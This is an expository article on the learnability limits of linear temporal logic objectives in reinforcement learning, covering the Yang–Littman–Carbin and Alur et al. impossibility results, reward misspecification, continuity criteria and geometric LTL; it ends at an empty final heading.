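# Do learnability limits undermine temporal logic as a way to specify safe objectives?

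## What does it mean to give a learning agent an objective in temporal logic?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about endless sequences of events, such as that something is always true or eventually becomes true. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking computer programs. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error in an unfamiliar environment, later adopted it to specify what the agent should achieve. Part of its appeal is that safety rules such as "never enter the water" translate into it almost word for word. But Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) that no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour in every environment after a bounded number of trials, unless a fixed number of steps always settles whether the formula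 is true.

### A robot, a flag and some water

A small example from Yang's (2025) MIT doctoral thesis, *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives*, illustrates most of the definitions. A robot starts in the upper left corner of a grid, where one tile holds a flag and some others are water. At every step the robot either stays put or tries to move to a neighbouring tile. When it tries to move, it slides in a random direction with probability 0.1. Its task is to reach the flag without stepping on water.

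The grid is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an environment in this field. An MDP has a finite set of states (here, the tiles), a finite set of actions, a starting state and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. Those probabilities don't depend on how the robot reached its current state.

What the robot does is a separate matter, and a policy supplies it: a rule that chooses the next action from what has happened so far. For the plain errand of reaching a target, a policy needs to look only at the current tile. Other tasks call for memory, for instance if there are two flags to visit in a set order. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, a survey of methods for analysing such models, note that a finite amount of memory is enough for the best policy on any LTL formula. Once a policy is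 in place nothing remains open but chance, and the MDP and the policy together fix a probability distribution over the robot's infinite runs. (The runs are infinite by convention. A robot that stops at the flag simply has a run that repeats the flag's tile forever.)

A formula is written in terms of propositions, which are true or false at each step. A classifier called the labelling function labels each state with the propositions that are true in it. In the grid, it marks some tiles "water" and one tile "goal". This is trivial on a drawing but much harder for a robot with a camera. If the classifier marks a shallow puddle as dry, a run through the puddle still satisfies the formula.

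From propositions one builds formulas with the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and with four operators about time:

- X a ("next"): a is true at the next step.
- G a ("always"): a is true now and at every later step.
- F a ("eventually"): a is true now or at some later step.
- a U b ("until"): b becomes true at some point, and a is true at every step before that.

The operators can be nested. For example, G F goal means that after every step the robot will eventually visit the flag again, so it visits the flag infinitely often.

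Yang writes the robot's task as F goal ∧ G ¬water, which means that it must eventually reach the flag and never step on water. Kwiatkowska and colleagues write the task of a very similar robot, on a three-by-two grid, as ¬hazard U goal, which means that it must avoid the hazard until it reaches the goal. Only the second formula allows the robot to step on water after it has reached the flag. The difference is harmless on Yang's grid because the robot can stay on the flag's tile without any risk of slipping. In a world where the robot could not stop, the choice of formula would matter, and the English sentence "reach the flag without stepping on water" does not determine which formula is right.

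The agent's objective is to maximise the satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a run of its policy in the given environment satisfies the formula. Each run counts as one or zero, so a run with a single wet step is as bad as a run with a hundred. In the small grid of Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the action "east" succeeds from one tile with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. A policy that keeps trying gets across within three steps with probability 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. It eventually gets across with probability 1, because a run of endless failures is possible but has probability zero.

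### What logic offers that a reward does not

Designers usually instruct a learning agent with a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. The agent then maximises the sum of these numbers, usually discounted so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. For the robot, a natural choice is a positive reward at the flag and a negative one on water, but the designer must still decide how negative to make it.

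Yang computes what happens on the grid when the reward at the flag is fixed and the penalty for water varies. If the penalty is too small, the robot takes the shorter route through the water. If it is too large, the robot never leaves the first tile, since standing still is the surest way to stay dry. At both extremes, the probability of reaching the flag dry is close to zero. It is highest for water rewards between about −4 and −0.5, and this range shifts when γ changes from 0.8 to 0.9. A workable penalty exists here, but finding it requires knowing how slippery the grid is, which a learning agent by assumption does not know.

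In an older example, from Littman, Topcu and colleagues' *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017), sometimes no penalty works. An agent has two routes to a goal. The first passes through a bad state for one step and then always reaches the goal. The second avoids bad states, except that with probability p the agent slips into one and stays there forever. If the task is to reach the goal without touching a bad state, the first route always fails and the second succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the second is better for any p below 1. Now suppose the agent instead gets a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty r for each step in a bad state, with a discount factor γ = 0.8. The first route incurs a penalty of r, while getting stuck on the second incurs a total discounted penalty of 5r. With p = 0.1, the second route's expected penalty is 0.5r, and any r above 0.16 makes the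 agent choose it. With p = 0.3, its expected penalty is 1.5r, so the agent prefers the first route, and raising r only strengthens that preference.

Littman and colleagues concede that the example is somewhat contrived, though they report having met the same difficulty in large, natural problems. It arises because rewards that depend only on the state of the environment make the agent count its visits to bad states, when all that matters is whether it has visited one. They also show that rewards can express the task correctly if they may depend on one remembered bit, which records whether the agent has already met a bad state. So the case for logic is more that a formula specifies what to remember and needs no retuning when the floor gets more slippery than that rewards can't express the task.

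LTL also cannot express every objective one might want. Yang's example is "reach the flag, then retrace your steps".

### Which formulas a finite stretch of behaviour can settle

Formulas differ in how much of a run one must see to know whether the run satisfies them, and learnability depends on this difference. Zohar Manna and Pnueli sorted formulas into a hierarchy, and Yang uses a version with seven classes. Most of these classes are simplest to define using the finite beginnings of a run, as *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) does. These definitions use a test that can be applied to a finite beginning, such as "no water so far" or "the latest tile is the flag", and specify how many of the run's beginnings must pass it.

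| Class | When a run satisfies the formula | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | The first H steps decide, for some fixed H | ¬water ∧ X ¬water: dry now and at the next step |
| Guarantee | At least one beginning passes the test | F goal: reaches the flag at some point |
| Safety | Every beginning passes | G ¬water: never touches water |
| Obligation | A logical combination of guarantee and safety | F goal ∧ G ¬water: reaches the flag and never touches water |
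| Recurrence | Infinitely many beginnings pass | G F goal: returns to the flag again and again |
| Persistence | All but finitely many beginnings pass | F G ¬water: dry for good from some point on |
| Reactivity | A logical combination of recurrence and persistence | G F goal ∧ F G ¬water |

The classification covers all of LTL, since every LTL formula is equivalent to one in the reactivity class, as *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023) recounts. At the other end, the finitary formulas are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee formulas. *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025) describes the same class more concretely, as exactly the properties that can be written with X as the only temporal operator.

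G safe and F goal are not finitary because no fixed number of steps H is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies them. A run that has been safe for H steps may stay safe forever or become unsafe at the next step. Likewise, a run that has not reached the goal in H steps may reach it later or never. After finitely many steps, we may know that a run has violated G safe but never that it has satisfied it, whereas for F goal we may know that a run has satisfied it but never that it has violated it. The robot's full task, F goal ∧ G ¬water, has both limitations. We can never know after finitely many steps that the robot has satisfied it, and a robot that stays on dry land forever without reaching the goal violates it, but not at any particular step.

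Any formula that is not finitary is an infinite-horizon formula. One can always make a related finitary formula by adding a deadline, as Yang and colleagues do with "reach the flag without stepping on water within 15 steps". In plain LTL, this makes the formula longer. They point out that "a holds for 100 steps" becomes a conjunction of 100 terms.

In this literature, "safety" is a technical term that has nothing to do with whether anyone is safe. A property is a safety property if every violation of it can be detected after finitely many steps. For example, G water, which requires the robot to stay in the water forever, is a safety property. G ¬water is also one, and it does sound like a safety rule. The robot can satisfy it with certainty by never leaving the first tile.

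### What it takes to have learned

The robot does not know the transition probabilities and has to find a good policy by sampling. Yang allows two ways of sampling. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot continues from wherever it lands or goes back to the starting corner. With a generative model, the learner can pick any tile and any action and sample what comes next. The generative model gives the learner more freedom, so anything impossible with it is also impossible in ordinary reinforcement learning.

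The standard of success is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Let V* be the best satisfaction probability that any policy could reach in the environment. A policy is ε-optimal if its own satisfaction probability is at least V* − ε. An algorithm is PAC if, for every ε > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1, it outputs an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ:

P(V^π ≥ V* − ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where π is the policy that the algorithm outputs and the probability is over the samples it happens to draw. Suppose that the best possible robot reaches the flag dry nine times in ten, and take ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Then the probability that training yields a robot that manages it at least 85 per cent of the time must be 0.99 or more. The quantities are easy to confuse. δ is about bad luck in training, ε is about the shortfall of the resulting policy, and neither is a bound on how often the robot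 gets wet. If the grid is so treacherous that V* is 0.2, a perfect learner still produces a robot that usually fails. The criterion also applies only to the policy delivered at the end, and puts no limit on the number of times the robot falls in while learning. (Other guarantees in the field do bound mistakes, or total losses, along the way.)

So far this concerns one algorithm in one environment. For the objective itself to be PAC-learnable, Yang requires a single function of 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions that bounds the number of samples in every MDP of that size. The bound cannot depend on the transition probabilities, because the learner does not know them. The same bound must therefore cover a grid on which the robot slips once in ten moves and a grid of the same size on which it slips once in a million. For a logical formula, the bound must also hold under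 every labelling, wherever the water is. Yang and colleagues had also required the bound to grow only polynomially in its inputs. Yang's thesis drops this requirement, so an objective fails its definition when, for some size, no finite number of samples is enough for all environments of that size.

Discounted rewards do meet the standard. Discounting shrinks the weight of later steps until they barely affect the total, and known algorithms learn near-optimal policies within a budget of the required kind. A robot trained on rewards can therefore come with a guarantee, but the guarantee is about its reward, and Yang's grid shows how much earning reward can differ from reaching the flag dry.

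### Stating, learning and checking

Describing temporal logic as making objectives "precise and verifiable" conflates three tasks, and the theorem about learnability has very different implications for each.

Stating the objective means choosing a formula and a labelling function. This requires no samples or environment, so F goal ∧ G ¬water is a definite objective whether or not anyone can learn it. The formula or the labels may still not match what the person wanted, as with the robot that obeys G ¬water by standing still.

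The PAC standard concerns whether an agent can use samples from an unknown environment to learn a policy that does nearly as well as possible on the objective.

Checking starts with a given policy and computes the probability that it satisfies the formula. If the MDP is known, this can be calculated even over an infinite horizon. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a method that first translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the labels one by one and keeps track of what matters about the past. It then combines the automaton with the MDP, so that each state of the combined model is a tile paired with an automaton state. A search through this model finds the sets of states where the robot can remain forever and satisfy the formula by doing so. This reduces the question about infinite runs to the probability of reaching one of these sets, which standard numerical methods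 compute. In the worst case, the running time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula but only polynomial in the size of the MDP. The same method can check a claim about all possible policies, such as that the robot reaches its goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8 whatever it does, or construct the best policy. Constructing a policy this way is not learning, because the transition probabilities are known from the start.

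Much experimental work checks agents without a model. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) trains agents to follow LTL formulas in general, including ones not seen in training, and tests them on a 7×7 grid of letters and on a simulated robot moving among coloured zones. It reports the success rate, the violation rate and the average number of steps. The rates are estimates from finitely many runs in particular environments. They can be good evidence that a policy usually succeeds there, but a run that has avoided water so far has not yet satisfied G ¬water, because the agent could still enter water later.

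## What exactly has been proved unlearnable, and why?

Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. The number of samples a learner needs can therefore be bounded in advance for "reach the flag without stepping on water within 15 steps", but not for "reach the flag without stepping on water" or "never step on water". They showed that finitary formulas are learnable even in ordinary reinforcement learning, and that the others are unlearnable even with a generative model.

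The positive half is the easier one. Take the task with the 15-step deadline. As in model checking, one pairs each tile with a state of the formula's automaton. The robot gets a reward of 1 when the automaton reaches its accepting state and nothing otherwise, so its expected total reward equals the satisfaction probability. No reward can arrive after step 15. The task has become an ordinary reward problem with a fixed horizon H, and algorithms with PAC guarantees for such problems already exist. The one that Yang uses, called ORLC, needs a number of samples of the order of

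(|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε) · log(1/δ),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of tile-automaton pairs. That second number can be enormous, since the automaton may be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. But the transition probabilities appear nowhere in the expression, because an event too rare to be likely within H steps has little effect on the satisfaction probability. Without a deadline this is no longer so.

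### Two buttons and one unknown

Picture a robot in front of two buttons. One button leads to a flag and the other to a pond, and wherever the robot ends up, it stays there forever. The buttons are unreliable. Each press works with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens and the robot has to press again. It cannot walk away. (Yang's own version is abstract, with a start state q, a good state g, a bad state h and two actions.)

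There are two such environments. In M₁, button 1 leads to the flag and button 2 to the pond. In M₂, the destinations are swapped. The task is F goal. The best satisfaction probability is 1 in both environments, because a robot that keeps pressing the correct button eventually reaches the flag. The learner knows everything except which environment it is in, and a single working press of either button would reveal that.

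Suppose that it has to choose a policy without having seen one. Let xₜ be the probability that the policy presses button 1 at the t-th attempt, given that all earlier attempts failed. The policy may have any amount of memory and randomness. Both buttons work equally often, so whatever the policy does, the first working press is the t-th one with probability p(1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹. In M₁ this press leads to the flag if the robot chose button 1, and in M₂ if it chose button 2. The satisfaction probabilities in the two environments are therefore

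V₁ = Σ p(1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹ · xₜ and V₂ = Σ p(1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹ · (1 − xₜ),

where the sums run over all t from 1 onwards. Added together they give Σ p(1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹, which is 1.

So a policy's success probabilities in the two environments can add up to at most 1. Always pressing button 1 gives 1 in M₁ and 0 in M₂. Tossing a coin at every press gives one half in each, and alternating between the buttons gives almost the same. An ε-optimal policy needs a success probability of at least 1 − ε. If ε is below one half, no policy can reach that in both environments, because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1.

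Now let the learner draw N samples before it chooses, and suppose that none of the presses works. Such a record is exactly as likely in M₁ as in M₂, because the environments differ only in where a working press leads. The learner's output therefore has the same distribution in both. Any policy it outputs is good enough for at most one of them, so the probability of a good enough output in M₁ and the probability of one in M₂ add up to at most 1. In at least one of the two environments, then, the learner fails at least half the time when it has seen no working press. The probability of seeing none in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, which makes the overall probability of failure in that environment at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. The PAC standard requires this to be no more than δ, and hence

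N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.05, the bound is 2,302 samples when p = 0.001 and about 2.3 million when p = 0.000001. For small p the bound is very nearly ln(1/(2δ))/p, so the number of samples is inversely proportional to the probability of the rare event. The other parameters matter much less. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.005 only doubles the bound, and ε doesn't appear at all, so the bound is the same whether a user accepts a policy 40 percentage points below the best or only a tenth of a point below.

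The bound is also exact for this pair of environments. A learner can press button 1 until it works and, if it never does, pick a button by coin toss. That learner fails with probability ½(1 − p)ᴺ, so it meets the standard as soon as N reaches the bound.

### The number of samples comes first

A computer can easily make 2.3 million button presses, and a learner that knew p could do so. F goal is still not PAC-learnable, because the definition requires the number of samples to be fixed before the environment is chosen. That number can depend only on ε, δ and the size of the environment, which here is three states and two actions. We can then choose an environment with p as small as we like.

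If someone claims that a million samples suffice for δ = 0.05, we can choose p = 0.0000001. A million presses then all fail with probability of about 0.9, and in one of the two environments the learner goes wrong at least 45 per cent of the time. If the claim is raised to a billion samples, we can choose a smaller p. For any given p, some number of samples is enough, but no single number is enough for every p. Both environments still have only three states, so the size of the environment doesn't indicate how many samples are needed.

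If p is positive, a learner that keeps sampling until a press works will stop with probability 1, after 1/p presses on average, and will then know the right button. This doesn't meet the definition, which requires a number of presses fixed in advance, because nobody can say beforehand how many presses it will take. If the buttons are dead (p = 0), the learner never stops, and it can never know whether they are dead or it just hasn't waited long enough.

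Exploration, the problem of getting an agent to visit the parts of its environment that matter, is a serious practical problem in reinforcement learning but plays no role here. The learner has a generative model, so it can take all N samples from the one state where there is something to find out. Both buttons are equally informative, so it cannot waste samples on the wrong one, and falling into the pond during training carries no penalty. The lower bound holds even if the learner knows the complete layout, including the value of p, and is ignorant only of which button is which, because no step in the derivation relied on ignorance of p. Knowing p lets the learner work out when it has enough samples, but doesn't reduce the number it needs.

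The impossibility result depends heavily, however, on allowing any environment. The argument assumes that the robot has no harmless third option, but on Yang's grid it can safely stand still. A learner in an arbitrary environment can't assume this, since it may slip at the next step even on a tile where it has stood still a million times.

### From one formula to all of them

Yang and colleagues extend the argument from F goal to every non-finitary formula by showing that each one can replace F goal in a suitable version of the two environments. They can choose the state labels to suit each formula because a PAC-learnable formula must be learnable under every labelling.

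What they need from the formula is an "uncommittable word". A word, here, is an endless sequence of labels. Suppose there are four finite sequences a, b, c and d with these properties:

- the word that begins with a and then repeats b forever satisfies the formula;
- the word that begins with a, repeats b any number of times, and then continues with c and an endless repetition of d violates it.

The first of these words is then uncommittable. Repeating b forever satisfies the formula, but no finite number of repetitions guarantees that the run will satisfy it. In the reverse definition, repeating b forever violates the formula, and the detour through c and d always satisfies it.

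For G safe, let a be empty, let b be "safe", and let c and d both be "unsafe". An endless run of safe steps satisfies the formula, but any finite number of safe steps followed by an unsafe one does not. In the two-button environments, let g and q, the state in which the robot waits for a press to work, be safe, and let h be unsafe. A run then violates G safe exactly if it enters h. Since the robot leaves q with probability 1, the probability of never entering h equals the probability of reaching g. Every policy thus has the same satisfaction probability for G safe as for F g in both environments, so the learner needs at least as many samples for G safe as for F g. With p = 0.000001, a learner that has drawn 2,302 samples has seen only safe states with probability 0.998, in which case it cannot tell which of its two actions will keep the robot safe.

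The same construction works for formulas that no single event can violate. One of Yang's examples is a monitoring program that must perform health checks infinitely often, G F check. Here b is "check", and c and d are "no check". The program violates the formula if it stops its checks for good, however long it has run them, but no single missed check violates it. In the corresponding environments, one action leads to a state where the checks continue and the other to a state where they never happen again. For F goal, b is instead "no goal", and c and d are "goal".

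It remains to show that every non-finitary formula has such a word. The formula's automaton accepts or rejects an endless sequence according to which of its internal states keep recurring. Because the automaton is finite, endless behaviour appears in it as cycles, which are either accepting or rejecting. If no accepting cycle reachable from the start has a path to a rejecting cycle, then a run is certain to succeed once it enters an accepting cycle, so every success can be recognised after finitely many steps. This is the definition of a guarantee formula, the class that includes F goal. Any formula outside this class therefore has a reachable accepting cycle with a path to a rejecting one. The path to the accepting cycle gives a, the cycle itself gives b, the path out gives c and the rejecting cycle gives d. The same argument with accepting and rejecting swapped shows that any formula that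 is not a safety formula has an uncommittable word of the mirror-image kind. Only finitary formulas belong to both classes, so every other formula has a word of at least one kind.

The proof does not apply to finitary formulas because they have no such words. If the first H steps determine whether the formula is satisfied, then c and d cannot change the result after H repetitions of b.

The result makes many standard reinforcement learning tasks formally unlearnable. Yang lists the cart-pole, in which a cart must keep a pole upright (G up), the mountain-car, which must eventually reach the top of a hill (F goal), and the pendulum, which must swing up and then stay up (F G up). Many algorithms do well on these tasks. The theorem rules out a guarantee, given in advance with a sample budget, that an algorithm will succeed whatever the physics turns out to be. Yang comments that if the cart-pole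 were on a planet with unknown laws of physics, no reinforcement learning algorithm could learn a near-optimal policy with high probability. Taken literally, this is too strong, because an algorithm might still balance the pole there, and probably would if the physics had no very rare surprises.

### What happens to existing algorithms

Yang also tested whether the effect shows up in algorithms that people use, taken from three earlier lines of work by Bozkurt, Sadigh and Hahn and their respective colleagues. These algorithms all train on a surrogate, a learnable objective that approaches the intended formula as some parameter tends to a limit.

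The main experiment used two-button environments and a formula of the form F goal. Yang tested five values of the probability p, from 0.1 down to 0.001, each about a third of the one before, and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. For each of the 105 combinations, Yang estimated how often the trained policy came within ε = 0.1 of the best one, repeating the training until the estimate's standard deviation was at most 0.01. Success required a frequency of at least 0.9, which corresponds to δ = 0.1.

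For each value of p, the success frequency rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples increases, and the curve lies further to the right when p is smaller. Yang reports detailed curves for one of the algorithms, Bozkurt and colleagues' version of Q-learning with several discount factors, and similar results for the rest. Someone who applies such an algorithm to a new problem doesn't know p, so they don't know which curve applies.

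Yang describes the number of samples needed to reach a frequency of 0.9 as growing "exponentially" as p decreases, but the theory doesn't predict exponential growth in the usual sense. With δ = 0.1, the lower bound is 16 samples at p = 0.1 and 1,609 at p = 0.001, so it grows roughly in inverse proportion to p. The bound is only a minimum, and an inefficient algorithm could need more samples, but growth that is exponential in 1/p would be far faster. If the requirement merely doubled each time 1/p rose by 10, it would be some 10²⁹ times larger at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.1, whereas all the curves reached the target within 100,000 samples. The description does fit if one counts by the number of zeros in p, as the experiment did in spacing its values, because under inverse proportion each additional zero multiplies the samples by ten. An event ten times rarer therefore takes about ten times as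 many samples to learn about, which is often feasible when one knows how rare the event is.

A further experiment used a grid adapted from a case study by Sadigh and colleagues, with p between 0.9 and 0.6 and up to 150,000 samples. The results were similar, but p never dropped below 0.6, so they provide little evidence about rare events. Both experiments show that existing methods need more samples as p falls, as the proof requires, but neither can establish an impossibility, since an algorithm not yet invented might do better.

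### A parallel result for safety

At about the same time, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety specifications. Their environments are slightly different and in some ways closer to those that cause concern in practice.

A robot starts in a room where, at each step, it can stay or move to a second room from which it cannot return. Its task is to never have an accident. In the first environment, the first room is safe, and the second room causes an accident with probability p at each step. In the second environment, the first room has this danger and the second room is safe. Staying forever is optimal in the first environment, and moving immediately is optimal in the second. Each avoids accidents with probability 1. No policy does well in both environments, because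 a policy that is ε-optimal in the first must stay forever with probability at least 1 − ε, and a robot that stays forever in the second eventually has an accident.

Alur and colleagues use another standard of success. Their algorithm outputs a new policy after every sample, and it counts as PAC if, with high probability, at most N of the policies it ever outputs are not ε-optimal. N must again depend only on quantities known beforehand, such as the numbers of states and actions. To show that no such algorithm exists, they consider its first 2N + 1 policies and choose p small enough that, with probability at least 0.9, 2N + 1 samples contain no accident. If the algorithm meets the bound of N with probability 0.9, then in each environment there is a probability of at least 0.8 that these samples contain no accident and the algorithm outputs at most N bad policies.

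They then run the algorithm in an imaginary third environment, where neither room is dangerous. An accident-free record is at least as likely there as in either of the other two. So with probability at least 0.8, at most N of the 2N + 1 policies are bad for the first environment, and the same holds for the second. But each policy is bad for at least one of the two, so these outcomes cannot both occur, and their probabilities cannot add up to 1.6.

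Alur and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of robustness. An objective is robust if a policy that is optimal in a sufficiently accurate model of the environment is also nearly optimal in the environment itself. Adapting an example by Littman and colleagues, they show that safety specifications are not robust. In their example, action a₁ keeps the agent safe forever, and action a₂ is certain to end in a violation. An arbitrarily small change to the transition probabilities can make a₂ the best choice, because an agent that relies on a₁ in the altered model eventually fails. An agent that plans with the altered model therefore chooses a₂, which satisfies the specification with probability 0 in the real environment, although a₁ would satisfy it with probability 1.

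The two-button example shows the same thing. If the task is to stay out of the water, a policy that always presses the pond button has satisfaction probability 1 when p is exactly 0, and 0 when p is 0.000001 or any other positive number. Estimating p to six decimal places does not help, because the learner has to know whether p is exactly zero, and no finite number of failed presses can establish that. Discounted rewards, by contrast, are robust, since a small error in the probabilities changes a policy's value only a little.

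The theorem of Alur and colleagues is weaker than that of Yang and colleagues in one important respect. As Yang points out, it establishes only that some safety specification is not learnable. The proof exhibits one, of the form "always b", and Alur and colleagues add that a modified proof covers reachability (F goals). This leaves open whether some other formula without a deadline is learnable. Yang and colleagues rule that out by showing that each non-finitary formula is unlearnable, so a designer who replaces "never touch water" with another formula gains nothing in learnability unless the new formula is finitary. Alur and colleagues also consider only simple safety specifications, which list the permitted labels and require every step to have one of them, and they do not give the learner a generative model. Yang regards these differences, and the different way of counting samples, as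 minor, and thinks that either proof could be adapted to the other's setting.

Both theorems concern learning from a number of samples known in advance. Neither rules out an algorithm whose policies approach the best one as the samples increase without limit, at a speed nobody can predict. Such an algorithm is easy to construct for the two-button example, since the learner only has to wait for a press that works. In 2021, Alur and colleagues left open whether a single algorithm can do the same for every LTL formula in every MDP.

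## Is the limit peculiar to temporal logic?

The two-button argument depends very little on logic. It requires an event that may take arbitrarily long to happen and an objective that gives the event full weight whenever it happens. Some reward functions are also objectives of this kind.

### Average reward and discounted reward

Suppose the designer drops the formula and gives the robot a reward of 1 for every step at the flag and 0 elsewhere. The long-run average, a common alternative to the discounted sum, turns this endless stream of rewards into one number by dividing the total over the first t steps by t and letting t grow without limit.

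Under the long-run average, a robot that reaches the flag gets 1 however late it arrives, and a robot that lands in the pond gets 0. The expected average is therefore the probability of reaching the flag, so the same lower bound applies. Alur and colleagues make the point more generally with reward machines, which are automata that assign rewards according to what has happened so far. Their machine for G safe gives a reward of 1 per step until the first accident and 0 afterwards. The expected long-run average then equals the satisfaction probability for every policy in every environment. A PAC algorithm for average reward would therefore also be a PAC algorithm for safety formulas, and none exists for those. The guarantees of existing learners for average reward hold only under assumptions about the environment.

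Average reward and temporal logic can rank behaviours differently. The formula G F goal requires the robot to keep returning to the flag forever. A machine that works in every environment must give a higher average reward for always being at the flag than for never being there. But a robot that visits once in a million steps receives almost the same average reward as one that never visits, although it satisfies the formula with certainty. Average reward will therefore be higher for a route that keeps the robot at the flag but has a small chance of failing at the outset than for one that visits rarely but never fails. Alur and colleagues conclude that no single machine whose only input is the labels can express G F goal through average reward.

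Discounting avoids the learning problem by giving late events almost no weight. If the robot gets a reward of 1 − γ for each step at the flag, scores stay between 0 and 1, and arriving at step t and staying there scores γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, the best policy for the two buttons scores about 0.09 if a press works with probability p = 0.001, and about 0.0001 if p = 0.000001. In the second case even the worst policy, which scores 0, is within 0.0001 of the best, so a learner that has to come within ε = 0.05 needs no samples.

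At this tolerance the choice of button matters only if p is above roughly 0.0005. For every such p, 4,400 presses are enough to find the right button with δ = 0.05. A single budget therefore works for all values of p, as the PAC definition requires, whereas no single budget does for F goal. The budget is proportional to 1/(1 − γ), so it rises to about 44 million presses for γ = 0.999999 and grows without bound as γ approaches 1.

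Discounting treats catastrophes the same way. With γ = 0.99, an accident at step 1,000 has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A robot that makes ten decisions a second reaches step 1,000 in 100 seconds.

### What makes an objective learnable

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) turned this observation into a general criterion in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. They treat an objective as any function that gives each infinite run a score. An objective is uniformly continuous if a long enough beginning of a run nearly fixes its score. More precisely, for every ε > 0, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs that agree for their first H steps have scores within ε of each other. They prove that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable.

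The table applies the criterion to several objectives, with all scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

| Objective | Largest difference between two runs that agree for H steps | With H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula settled within 15 steps | 0 once H reaches 15 | 0 |
| Discounted reward, γ = 0.99 | γᴴ | 0.00004 |
| G safe | 1 | 1 |
| F goal | 1 | 1 |
| Long-run average reward | 1 | 1 |

For any H, two runs can agree for their first H steps and still receive opposite scores under G safe or F goal, so neither formula is finitary and both fail the test.

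Since a formula scores every run 0 or 1, two scores that differ by less than 1 are equal. A formula is therefore uniformly continuous exactly when it is finitary, so the condition in the LTL theorem is equivalent to the general criterion for LTL formulas.

The proof reduces the objective to one with a deadline. Given ε, it finds a number of steps H that guarantees a precision somewhat finer than ε. It then replaces the objective with an approximation that depends only on the first H steps of a run and scores the run as if it repeated one arbitrary state and action forever after. The approximation becomes an ordinary reward problem if the learner treats the whole history as its current state and receives the score as a single reward at step H. An existing algorithm, ORLC, which was also used for finitary formulas, then finds a near-optimal policy. Yang and colleagues divide ε by two to leave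 room for errors. This is not quite enough, because the approximation can underestimate the best policy's value and overestimate the learned one's, but dividing by three fixes the proof.

This shows that a finite number of samples is enough, but that number can be impractically large. With γ = 0.99 and a precision of 0.01, H is 459. On a grid of nine tiles with five actions, there are more than 10⁷⁵⁰ histories of that length, and ORLC's sample bound grows with the number of states. For discounted reward, other algorithms need far fewer samples, with a bound polynomial in the size of the environment. For an unfamiliar objective, passing the test means only that some finite number of samples is enough.

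A second version of the criterion also takes computation into account. An objective is computable if a program that reads a run step by step can estimate its score to within 2⁻ⁿ, for every n, after reading finitely many steps. G safe is not computable. After some finite stretch of safe steps, the program would have to output an estimate within ¼ of the true score, but the run could still score 1 or 0, and no number is within ¼ of both. Every computable objective is uniformly continuous, and the program can be used to calculate H from ε, so the learner becomes an algorithm that one could in principle run.

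Under either version, an objective can depend on the past and still be learnable. Reward machines with discounting pass the test, even though their rewards depend on history, because the discount bounds the effect of everything after step H. Learnability also doesn't depend on whether LTL can express the task. Yang's example "reach the flag, then retrace your steps" cannot be expressed in LTL and is not computable, but adding a deadline of 30 steps makes it learnable.

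The criterion is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. Yang and colleagues construct an objective that gives a score of 0 to one sequence, abaabaaab and so on with ever longer blocks of a, and a score of 1 to every other sequence. No finite prefix of that sequence determines its score, so the objective is not continuous. But in a finite environment, a policy that looks only at the current state produces that sequence with probability zero, so a learner can output any such policy without drawing a sample. Yang and colleagues know of no similar objective in the literature, and conjecture that the criterion covers most, if not all, known learnable objectives.

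### Temporal operators that expire

One can keep the notation of temporal logic and build the discount into its operators. Littman and colleagues gave an environment in which an infinite-horizon objective is intractable to learn, and proposed geometric LTL as a remedy. In geometric LTL, each G, F or U has a timer with a fixed probability θ of running out at each step. G safe is then true if nothing unsafe happens before its timer runs out, and F goal is true if the robot reaches the goal before its timer runs out. A run's score is the probability, over the random timers, that the formula is true.

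Yang's example is to reach the flag without stepping on water before a timer runs out. The timer has probability θ = 1/15 of running out at each step, so it lasts 15 steps on average. If two runs agree for H steps, their scores can differ only if the timer outlasts those steps, which has probability (14/15)ᴴ. This is about 0.001 for H = 100 and approaches zero as H grows, so the objective is continuous and therefore learnable.

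Formulas with several timers are learnable too, but the horizon grows quickly with the number of timers. The proof by Yang and colleagues uses a horizon long enough that, with high probability, all the timers run out on the same step at least once, since nothing after that step can affect the result. Two timers with θ = 1/15 both run out on a given step with probability 1/225, so the same precision of 0.001 takes about 1,550 steps.

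The geometric version changes the meaning of the formula. With θ = 0.01, a run that is safe until an accident at step 1,000 violates G safe but scores about 0.99996. If the robot really has a one per cent chance of going out of service at each step, that score is right, because it is the probability that the robot retires before the accident. If the robot stays in service, the formula still reads "always safe" but gives a nearly perfect score to a run that ends in an accident.

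### The river and the ferry

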